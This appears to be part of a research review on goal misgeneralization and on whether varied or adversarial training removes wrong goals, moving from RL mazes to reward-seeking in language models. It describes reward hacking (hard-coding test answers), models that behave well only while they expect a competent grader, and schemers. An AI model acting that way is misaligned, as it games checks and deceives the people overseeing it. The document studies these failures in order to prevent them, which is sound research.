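In a replication of the CoinRun experiment, training on many more levels did not correct the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents on almost 100 million levels, about 1,000 times as many as Langosco and colleagues had used. The coin was always at the end, and the agents again learned to run there. On levels where the coin had been moved, they scored nearly the same whether or not it was visible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident. The researchers then trained agents on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth. These agents went for the coin wherever it was, including parts of the level where no training coin had ever been. Even this small variation made running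 to the end an unreliable way to get the coin during training.

In other cases the relevant feature was harder to spot. Monster Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, is a small grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. If it has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. A good player therefore collects shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

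Shah and colleagues trained some agents on games of 25 steps and others on games of 100 or 200. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, which is at least 120 million games for those trained on the short ones. But monsters almost always survived the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short games rarely encountered situations where shields were worthless. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem, so the useful variety came from making the games longer.

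The agents trained on short games did not ignore apples entirely, so their goal fell between the right one and "always prefer shields". Whether that counts as goal misgeneralization depends on how much reward an agent must lose for the term to apply. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the 2022 definition by Langosco and colleagues requires low reward but doesn't formally specify how low.

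The fixed feature can also be another agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a 3D world with randomly generated obstacles. The order changed with every game, and in training a partner often demonstrated it. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it could see the rewards it had just received. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it despite the penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Training had varied the worlds and the orders but never included a partner that went to wrong spheres. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

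Coevolving training changes an agent's partners and opponents, but this helps correct a wrong goal only if the changes create situations where the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behavior. For example, a mouse chased by a cat that gets faster every day learns to dodge. But if the cheese always stays in the corner, the mouse may never be penalized for seeking the corner instead of the cheese.

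### Training that never ends

Perhaps an agent could simply keep learning after deployment, so that a wrong goal is corrected as soon as it starts to cost reward. Shah and colleagues tested this idea with an agent that chops down trees on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent gets 1 point per tree and learns continuously, with no separate test and no resets. The grid holds at most ten trees. When there are fewer, the chance $r$ that a new one appears depends on the number $n$ still standing:

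$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance that a new tree grows is about 0.29 when nine trees are standing, about 0.09 when one is, and one in a million when none are. So the best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce.

At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. Getting better at chopping always earned more reward then, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both fitted everything that had happened so far. As the agent's skill grew, it cleared the trees from most of the 256 copies of the grid it was learning in, and reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and after that to chop freely only when at least seven were standing.

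Continual training corrected the behaviour here, but only after the damage was done, and the recovery depended on the one-in-a-million chance of regrowth. When Shah and colleagues set that chance to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered, because with no trees left it had nothing to learn from.

This example is less clear-cut than the moved coin, because one could reasonably say that the agent didn't have a wrong goal and just didn't know how trees grow back. The lesson about never-ending training holds on either reading. The agent's own growing skill created the situation in which its old behaviour failed, and it could only correct that behaviour by experiencing the failure.

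### The same pattern in language models

Two recent experiments show the same pattern in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart of the fixed coin in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A in one version, while its position varied in the other. The problems were equally diverse in both versions, and the reward was correct on every problem.

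The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got 67% right after training with varied positions, choosing A about a third of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Some models could still do the mathematics. One correctly calculated that one drink cost $2 more than another, then chose option A, which was 3. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of answers.

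The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in fields such as biology and management, the small model chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after training with varied positions. The researchers also asked it to help choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It picked killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and in none when it was option B. This is a single prompt, but the swap shows that the model was following the option's letter rather than its content.

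Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Always choosing A would have earned them just as much, so reward cannot explain the difference. Perhaps these models already solved enough of the problems that always choosing A would have added little reward. Size doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31% correct.

Adding the missing variety afterwards did not reliably fix the problem. Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the answers in varied positions. Some recovered, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

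A careful designer would notice if the correct answer were always at A, but could easily miss the flaw that Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They trained a model on mathematics problems with instructions that always asked for the final answer in a box, so "use the format the user asks for" and "use a box" earned the same reward. Before this training, the model gave its answer after four hash marks 95% of the time when asked to. In four of five training runs, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and the model nearly always used a box instead. In the fifth, it rose slightly. The four runs therefore weakened an existing behaviour that nobody had meant to change.

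### Could a rich enough world vary everything?

The best reply is that these experiments are artificially narrow. CoinRun puts the coin at the end of every level by default, and Langosco and colleagues deliberately fixed the cheese in one corner of the maze. In a rich enough world, objects would appear in many different places and partners would sometimes be wrong, without anyone having to anticipate the proxy goals. The 2% result supports this reply. Suppose a generator varies 1,000 features independently, and each takes an unusual value in 2% of levels. An average level then has 20 unusual features, and 100,000 levels include about 2,000 unusual cases of each feature.

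The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only if the generator can vary the feature. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout any training run. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. It could learn "book a restaurant" instead of "arrange what the user prefers", and no amount of variety in friends, dates or cuisines would reveal the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more hopeful because simulators and AI-generated worlds now offer a very wide range of situations. They acknowledge that other methods may be necessary if none of the available levels separates the goals.

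The features also have to vary independently. If every world that moves the coin puts the end wall beside it, the goal "go to the wall" survives. Unusual levels must also be common enough, and pursuing the wrong goal in them must lose enough reward, to change what the agent learns. In CoinRun, making 2% of levels unusual was enough, but the mazes with cheese near the corner show that frequent variation can be too mild.

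Finally, the reward has to be right on the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but concede that rewards may be wrong in such cases. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer's verdicts as the reward. On simple code the engineer is always right, so "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. Code with subtle bugs that the engineer misses would separate the two goals, but training on it would reward the second and eliminate the first, which is the one the designer wanted. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible on that reward will reproduce the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistakes.

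## Whether adversarial level design removes wrong goals

A designer who knows that an agent runs to the corner can fix the training by moving the cheese, but someone first has to notice what the agent has learned. If a wrong goal loses reward on some level, an algorithm that searches for high regret, or lost reward, might find that level without anyone having identified the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined this idea with two theorems and a set of experiments. Their work is the most direct comparison so far of how adaptive and fixed training affect an agent's goals.

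### When a level can tell two goals apart

Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde R$ a proxy goal, with $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ as a policy's expected returns on a level under each. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

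Training on such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best true return:

$$\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)>C\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$$

The word "some" matters when the cheese is near the middle of the maze, because one short route to the corner may cross the cheese while another misses it. The second route makes the maze distinguishing, even though a mouse that takes the first loses no reward. If walls seal off the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies, because no policy can earn any reward there.

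Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels are $C$-distinguishing. After training, a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets are $C$-distinguishing. The agent is most likely to learn a wrong goal when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and a wrong goal matters most when $\beta$ is close to 1.

### Two theorems

Real training stops before it reaches a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow training to end at any policy that scores within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable score. They then ask which policies meet this condition.

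In a hypothetical case, 1% of training levels and 90% of later levels are distinguishing, and the tolerance is 0.02. For simplicity, perfect play always earns 1.

| | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Return on non-distinguishing levels | 1 | 1 |
| Return on distinguishing levels | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss in training | 0 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case regret | 0 | 1 |
| Average loss after training | 0 | 0.9 |

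Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed distribution. The corner-runner's average loss of 0.01 is within the tolerance, so training may stop there. The first theorem generalizes this. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy passes training but afterwards pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. By definition, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, and it loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

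The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, where training tries to minimize the agent's worst-case expected regret. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return on every distribution of levels, including the one it meets after training. When the agent can see the whole level, one policy can play every level perfectly, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of it therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and its average regret can't be higher. The corner-runner doesn't meet this condition because it has a regret of 1 on some levels.

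This second proof does not depend on the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers wrong goals that nobody has thought of. If the adversary is imperfect but always picks levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest possible, the agent's loss is still at most $\varepsilon+\eta$. Conversely, any policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution passes this test.

The first theorem shows that a wrong goal can survive, but not how likely this is. The second assumes that training has achieved a loss of 0.02 on the worst level in a huge space, which is far more difficult than achieving an average loss of 0.02. It moves the problem from the choice of goal to the quality of the search, and only experiments can show whether present algorithms search well enough.

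Both theorems measure loss against perfect play. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes this practice, which is common in alignment theory, because an agent can fall short of the best outcome and still do good. It proposes comparing the agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed one. In the cheese maze that baseline is zero, since without a mouse nobody collects the cheese. A mouse that runs to the corner is useless there but can't do harm, so the maze experiments measure how often a wrong goal appears but not how bad it would be elsewhere.

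### Three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze worlds on a 13-by-13 grid, with walls placed at random. The agent sees the entire maze and has at most 128 steps.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Level where the goals come apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
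| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys for their own sake as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the second world, touching the dish ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets nothing. The third adapts the keys-and-chests game that Langosco and colleagues used.

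The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also ran training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They compared three training methods. Domain randomization draws new levels at random. Prioritized level replay stores high-regret levels and repeats them, and ACCEL also makes edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls and starting positions, but they couldn't move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make copies of a distinguishing level, but it couldn't edit any other level into one.

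The researchers ran each of the two adaptive methods with two measures of regret. The practical measure is the highest return any attempt has earned on a level minus the agent's latest average there. The exact measure uses the true best return instead of the highest earned so far, which the researchers computed with a shortest-path algorithm. For keys and chests, this meant checking 21,600 orders of collection per level. Results with the exact measure show what a better estimator might achieve.

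### How rare the useful levels can be

With random levels, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had been enough to greatly reduce this failure.

The adaptive methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, both methods, with either measure of regret, produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some combinations still did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the adaptive methods overall.

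At the smallest share, 0.001%, a run with random levels included only about 16 mazes with the cheese placed freely. Training in the two cheese worlds lasted 200 million steps, and each fresh maze got 128 steps of play, so such a run used about 1.6 million mazes in total. ACCEL drew roughly the same number of fresh mazes, so it had about as few with freely placed cheese to start from.

A corner-runner has high regret on such a maze, so ACCEL stores it. Each time the agent trains on the maze, ACCEL makes a copy with 12 small changes but leaves the cheese in place. The copy usually has high regret too, so the store soon holds many variants, whereas prioritized replay can only repeat the original. In both cheese worlds, with either measure of regret, the adaptive methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have. They also did so in keys and chests with exact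 regret. The increase shrank as distinguishing levels became rarer in the underlying distribution, and below some frequency most of the methods failed.

The agents trained on random levels failed because they had learned the wrong goal. They still earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy goal, which the researchers measured but never rewarded. Success was incomplete. The researchers tested one agent from each setting in the corner maze on 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with more advanced methods got the cheese in more positions, but some agents still failed when it was on particular squares, which wouldn't happen with a policy that minimized worst-case regret.

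### Other explanations for the result

The adaptive methods require playing extra levels to score them, and a run in the two cheese worlds took about 80 minutes instead of 40. This extra computing might explain their advantage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by training agents on random levels in the dish maze for up to 1.5 billion steps, 7.5 times the usual length. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the longer training gradually corrected the goal. At smaller shares it helped less, and the agents remained worse than most of the adaptively trained ones were after 200 million steps. This evidence comes from three runs per setting in a single world, but it is hard to reconcile with extra computing being the only reason for the adaptive methods' advantage.

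The benefit in the main experiments came from searching for levels where the agent could do better, not just from making levels hard. Agents trained with adversaries that minimized their return, instead of maximizing their regret, failed to learn the right goal and did badly even on ordinary levels. In the corner maze, in most settings, about 80% of the levels stored during this training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner.

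The exact thresholds depend on the researchers' design choices. In the dish maze, the agent's input marks the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish only once, every method was fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Extra markings made random training much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the adaptive methods. The 1% threshold is therefore specific to this maze and its input, and can't be used as a safe percentage for other environments.

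Milder variation gave a similar pattern. In one set of runs, the only training levels that distinguished seeking the cheese from going to the corner had the cheese in a square region around the corner, while the test levels had it anywhere in the maze. Agents trained on random levels scored poorly for every region size, but the adaptive methods sometimes produced agents that sought the cheese wherever it was. This is encouraging because, in practice, the levels that separate two goals may separate them only slightly.

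### If no training level tells the goals apart

Neither replay nor the main version of ACCEL can help when no levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. There are no such levels to store or copy, and the corner-runner has no regret on any maze it meets. This is the ambiguous training that Friedl and colleagues describe.

What happens next depends on which edits the algorithm may make. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four rules, each with 12 changes per copy:

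- **The edits never move the cheese.** This is the main version.
- **The last edit resets the cheese.** It goes to a random square at the same rate as in the original distribution, and otherwise to the corner. If that rate is 1%, then 99% of copies of a useful maze end up with the cheese back in the corner.
- **Each edit has a 1-in-12 chance of resetting the cheese in this way.** About 35% of copies escape a reset altogether.
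- **The last edit always puts the cheese on a random square.**

The second rule did worse than the first because it kept destroying useful levels, and the third performed between the two. With the fourth, the algorithm filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the original distribution contained none, and ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal. This worked with both estimated and exact regret.

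The fourth rule shows that an adversary can go beyond the levels its designers supplied. The designers didn't have to suspect the corner in particular, which is a real advantage, but they did have to let the editor move the cheese. The second theorem has the same limit, because its guarantee covers only distributions over the levels available to the adversary. A wrong goal can survive even a perfect search if no available level distinguishes it from the intended goal.

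### If the reward is wrong on rare levels

The theorems and experiments also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. Such levels are unusual, so designers are less likely to have checked them. If the reward is wrong there, a regret-seeking algorithm could amplify the error. Suppose a faulty sensor rewards the mouse for reaching the corner in one maze out of 10,000, although the cheese is elsewhere. When mazes are sampled at random, a mouse that seeks the cheese loses at most 0.0001 of average return, so training puts little pressure on it to change. But its measured regret on the faulty maze is close to 1, so an adversary will store that maze, repeat it and perhaps copy it.

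If the mouse can tell faulty mazes from normal ones, it may learn to run to the corner only in the faulty ones. If it can't, the two kinds of maze train it towards conflicting behaviours. Either way, a mistake that was too rare to matter has become a regular part of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain on rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there, but they did not test this.

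Irreducible regret, which can arise when the agent sees only part of a level, also weakens the guarantee. The possible loss grows by the difference between the highest irreducible regret and the irreducible regret on the levels the agent later meets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the layered training proposed by Beukman and colleagues as a possible remedy.

### If the regret estimate is wrong

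The clearest failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random levels. In the cheese mazes, a mouse may reach the cheese once by chance, and its usual failures then count as regret. But a good result in keys and chests requires opening several chests in quick succession, which an agent seldom does by luck in a maze with only three chests.

The estimated regret on such a maze is then too low, and the algorithm may more often select mazes with ten chests, where collecting every key does little harm. ACCEL also makes edited copies of these ten-chest mazes, which may be why the bad estimate hurt ACCEL even more than it hurt replay. ACCEL succeeded in the same world when it used exact regret, so the editing itself did not cause the failure.

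Researchers have since proposed better regret estimates, but they have tested how the estimates affect the agent's ability, not which goal it learns. The closest case is a maze by Mead and colleagues in which a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the target. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk around the door. The few mazes that require the key resemble distinguishing levels because they are rare and ordinary practice doesn't prepare the agent for them. Replay did extremely poorly with either of the two older regret estimates, but much better with the one Mead and colleagues propose.

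Mead and colleagues also trained a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view. The generator can learn which additions caused trouble before the attempt ends. It beat replay in the key maze, and its lead grew when training mazes measured 17 or 21 squares across instead of 13. Training took about four times as long. The result suggests that choosing from random levels works less well as the space of possible levels grows, which is also when designers would most want an algorithm to find the rare levels.

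However, the new estimate ignores levels the agent has never solved, which is a drawback for removing wrong goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner may never have reached the cheese in the mazes that would correct it, in which case the estimate ignores those mazes.

The learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues use has the same weakness. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* raises the same objection and instead trains a classifier to predict which levels are feasible. In a task with only success and failure, feasibility largely determines the best possible return. Learnability might still work early in training, while the mouse wanders enough to sometimes find displaced cheese. It did poorly when Mead and colleagues tested it in the key maze. Other researchers still use it, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum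 Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*.

*TRACED* adds a term for errors in predicting what happens next in the environment. It proves that, with the right weight on this term, the combined estimate has a tighter worst-case error than one common estimate alone. The term should help the algorithm find levels whose workings the agent hasn't learned yet. But an agent that has learned to run to the corner may predict every step correctly, and then the term won't detect that it is running to the wrong place.

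Rutherford and colleagues also propose a potentially useful test for finished agents. They draw 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and then rerun it on the levels where it did worst. This finds failures that an average over all levels would hide. But if the cheese is outside the corner in only one maze per 10,000, a sample would contain one such maze on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none. Training that draws levels at random can miss rare levels for the same reason.

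### How long a wrong goal lasts

The closest follow-up is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which tracked how the goal changed during training without an adversary. It simplified the corner maze to an 11-by-11 area with no inner walls. The cheese appeared on a random square in a fixed share of levels, between 40% and 70%, and in the top-left corner in the rest. The researchers trained 14 or 15 agents for each of 12 settings.

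In a typical run, with the cheese placed at random on 60% of levels, the mouse first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed firmly for the corner, reaching the cheese if it lay on a short route there. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each stage lasted a long time and ended quite suddenly. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have learned to run to the corner, even with the cheese placed at random on most levels. In some other settings, the agents skipped the second stage.

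Elliott and colleagues explain the order by a trade-off between regret and complexity. In an idealized learner, a simple policy with higher regret can beat a more complex policy with lower regret until the number of attempts reaches $n^*$, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

Here $\delta\lambda$ is how much more complex the better policy is, and $\delta G$ is how much less regret it has. Across 25 agents, the complexity measure averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

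The formula suggests why an adversary would help. The mouse in the second stage loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner, so $\delta G$ is proportional to the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere. If that share falls from 60% to 0.01%, the right-hand side becomes 6,000 times as large, and the idealized learner needs more than 6,000 times as many attempts to switch. An adversary that raises the share would reduce the number of attempts needed. The dish-maze result fits this, since longer training on random levels eventually corrected the goal at 0.1% but not at much lower shares. But Elliott and colleagues stress that the link between their idealized learner and ordinary training is an open problem, and they did not test an adversary.

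### Learning opponents and language models

None of the 2025 and 2026 follow-ups found for this report repeats the comparison with opponents that learn or with language models. The evidence that adaptive training corrects goals therefore comes from small mazes where one algorithm chose the levels for one agent.

The closest work involving opponents studies skill rather than goals. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that searches for situations in simulated football where an already trained policy, TiZero, has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best possible play. Because the best possible play is unknown, MADRID compares TiZero with reference policies instead. In about 90% of the situations it found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. Examples include offsides and an own goal.

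A similar comparison could expose a wrong goal. The reference agent would need the right goal but not much skill, since a clumsy mouse that seeks the cheese would outscore a skilled one that runs to the corner on most levels that distinguish the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate the best return, but two networks trained on the same levels might both learn to run to the corner, and the estimated regret would then be close to zero.

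They also argue that the approach should improve as AI advances, because a more capable adversary can find or build rarer levels. This is plausible, but it depends on the adversary improving at least as fast as the space of situations grows, which their experiments don't measure.

It would be fairly easy to test this on language models with problems whose answers can be checked. The best score on a solvable problem is known, so regret is the model's failure rate. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues where the correct answer was always option A, an adversary that could reorder the options would have found high-regret problems as soon as a model relied on the letter. An adversary that could only write new mathematics problems, with the answer still at A, would have found none that penalized relying on the letter.

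## When varied training favours pursuing the reward itself

A model that works out which option the grader will accept, and then chooses it, picks the right option wherever the answer key is correct. An adversary that reorders the options would not catch this model. New kinds of problem wouldn't catch it either, and they may make this strategy more common.

The argument that varied training favours pursuing the reward itself starts from the behavioral selection model, an informal theory of which patterns of thinking become more common in reinforcement learning. It holds that a pattern spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it reinforced. How common the pattern was at the start also matters, much as a prior does in Bayesian reasoning.

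Suppose a language model is trained on 100 kinds of programming task. Learning the quirks of one charting library raises its score on one of them, while working out what the tests will check may raise its score on all 100, so all 100 reinforce that habit. Redwood Research gives this as one possible reason training might favour a single goal that applies in every context. Another is that training may be biased towards simple rules.

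### Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking

People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with four cases:

| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Does something unintended that scores well** | A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points | A model sees that it could hard-code the answers to the tests, concludes that this would score higher, and does it |
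| **Behaves as intended** | A model solves a coding task without thinking about its score | A model sees the same shortcut, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and leaves it alone |

A model that pursues reward is hardest to detect when it doesn't take the shortcut. It behaves well as long as it predicts that its grader will be competent, so its designers see only good behaviour.

Redwood Research's wider term, fitness-seeking, covers AI systems that pursue whatever causes training to select their behaviour. A schemer also behaves in ways that training selects, but only as a means to some long-term goal of its own. Redwood Research suggests that scheming is more complicated because a schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether behaving this way still serves its goal. If training never exercises that reasoning, it might fade, leaving an ordinary fitness-seeker.

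Some people find reward seeking less worrying when it is limited to the current episode. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* recalls that a common first reaction to the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, late in its training was that it was "just" seeking reward on the current episode. An AI system that cares only about its current task has less reason to plan against its developers over months, though it could still cheat on that task.

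### The first step of a toy model

*Physics of RL* turns the argument about variety into equations. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If $p$ is the chance of the first kind, $s$ the average reward it earns and $l$ the average reward without such reasoning, the expected reward is

$$R=p\,s+(1-p)\,l$$

The post calls $l$ the local skill because it comes from methods that work on one task and may not carry over to others. Training can raise $p$, $s$ or $l$. Each is a logistic function of its own parameter, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Training changes each parameter in proportion to how much a small increase in it would add to $R$.

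In a hypothetical case, a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and earns 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't, and all three parameters learn equally fast.

| What training can change | Size of the push | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model reasons about reward | $p(1-p)(s-l)$ | 0.002 |
| How well it does when it reasons about reward | $p\,s(1-s)$ | 0.0024 |
| Local skill | $(1-p)\,l(1-l)$ | 0.24 |

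Reasoning about reward earns 50% more reward than the local skill, but training reinforces the local skill about 120 times more strongly. This is because the model hardly ever reasons about reward, so training has few examples of it to reinforce.

Now suppose there are $N$ tasks and the habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully, so that reinforcing it on one task strengthens it equally on all the others, while local skills don't transfer at all. The habit then receives $N$ pushes of 0.002, while each local skill still receives a single push of 0.24. The totals are equal at about 120 tasks.

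### How much variety it would take

Equal pushes at the start don't mean that reward-seeking wins. The habit starts at 1% and has a long way to climb, while the local skill needs to rise only from 0.4 to 0.6 before reasoning about reward stops paying extra. A simplified calculation shows how this race goes. If $s$ stays at 0.6, dividing one rate of change by the other gives

$$\int_{0.01}^{p}\frac{dq}{q^2(1-q)}=N\int_{0.4}^{0.6}\frac{0.6-l}{l^2(1-l)^2}\,dl\approx 0.33\,N$$

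where $p$ is how common reward-seeking has become by the time the local skill catches up.

| Number of tasks | Reward-seeking when local skill catches up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 120 | 1.6% |
| 250 | 5% |
| 300 | 22% |
| 330 | 99% |

At 120 tasks the habit has barely grown. Between 250 and 330 it goes from rare to nearly universal, because every increase in $p$ gives training more examples to reinforce. In the full model, $s$ also improves with practice, which lowers the number of tasks needed. This improvement also makes a large lead last, since a model that nearly always reasons about reward gets little practice at anything else.

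*Physics of RL* defines the tipping point, which it calls the critical diversity, as the smallest number of environments at which the trained model's average rate of reward-seeking passes a chosen threshold. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. Likewise, in the simplified calculation, lowering the starting rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of tasks needed to reach 50% from about 310 to about 3,100.

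The post also simulates less uniform worlds. Each environment has a position in an abstract space, and habits and skills transfer more between environments that are closer together. Starting rates, skills and learning speeds vary across environments. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments and three different arrangements of the space, more variety again produced more reward-seeking. These simulations assumed that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. The post rescaled the distances to keep the critical diversity within range, so only the slopes are meaningful, and not the actual numbers of environments.

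Both assumptions could fail. If reasoning about reward earns no more than working normally and is no easier to improve, training would not favour it. *Physics of RL* finds that training can still favour such reasoning without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it fast enough. One reader of the post suggested that thinking about the score might lead a model to try useful strategies it would otherwise miss, but that a more specific drive, such as wanting the code to run fast, might lead it to better ones.

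### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that the two skills improve separately. In reality, a model that learns to program better will usually score better whether or not it is thinking about the grader. The post suggests that including this overlap would make reward-seeking more likely, since reasoning about the grader would then benefit from everything else the model learned. It also assumes that the pushes from different environments add up, and that the model trains on all the environments in parallel. The post tries a curriculum of increasing difficulty instead, which seems to lead to similar conclusions.

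One reader wanted the model to include a penalty for learning. A single general habit might then be favoured because it avoids the need to learn hundreds of separate skills. But reasoning about reward may be useful only to a model that already has the local skill. For example, knowing that a grader prefers fast code doesn't help a model that can't write fast code. If so, reasoning about reward adds to the penalty without adding much reward, and training should not produce it.

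*Physics of RL* proposes testing the equations on small language models. Researchers would first set up training so that reasoning about reward gives a model a known advantage, and use examples to make the habit common enough for a short training run to reinforce. They would then train the model on one environment at a time and measure how much the habit and the local skills carry over to the others. Finally, to test the claim about variety directly, they would train on larger and larger sets of environments and see whether the habit can start out less common and still be reinforced.

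*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends the idea beyond a toy setting. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other misaligned behaviour, wrote it with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

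The condition of fixed compute matters because more varied training then gives each local skill less practice, without strengthening the general habit in absolute terms. In the toy model, if all 100,000 attempts are in one environment, its local skill gets all of them. If they are spread over 100 environments, each local skill gets 1,000, while a habit that transfers fully still benefits from all 100,000.

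A framework can correctly explain how traits spread without showing which traits will spread in a particular AI model. Predicting that requires measuring how often reasoning about reward leads to higher reward, how common such reasoning is to begin with, and how well it transfers.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking models from aligned ones by changing what a model believes about its grader. They make two copies of a model and train each on a different large set of invented documents. One set describes a grader that likes one thing and an authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that likes the opposite. The other set swaps these preferences. Both copies then get the same task, which mentions neither preference. The more the copies' behaviour diverges, each towards what it believes its grader likes, the more reward-seeking the original model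 is.

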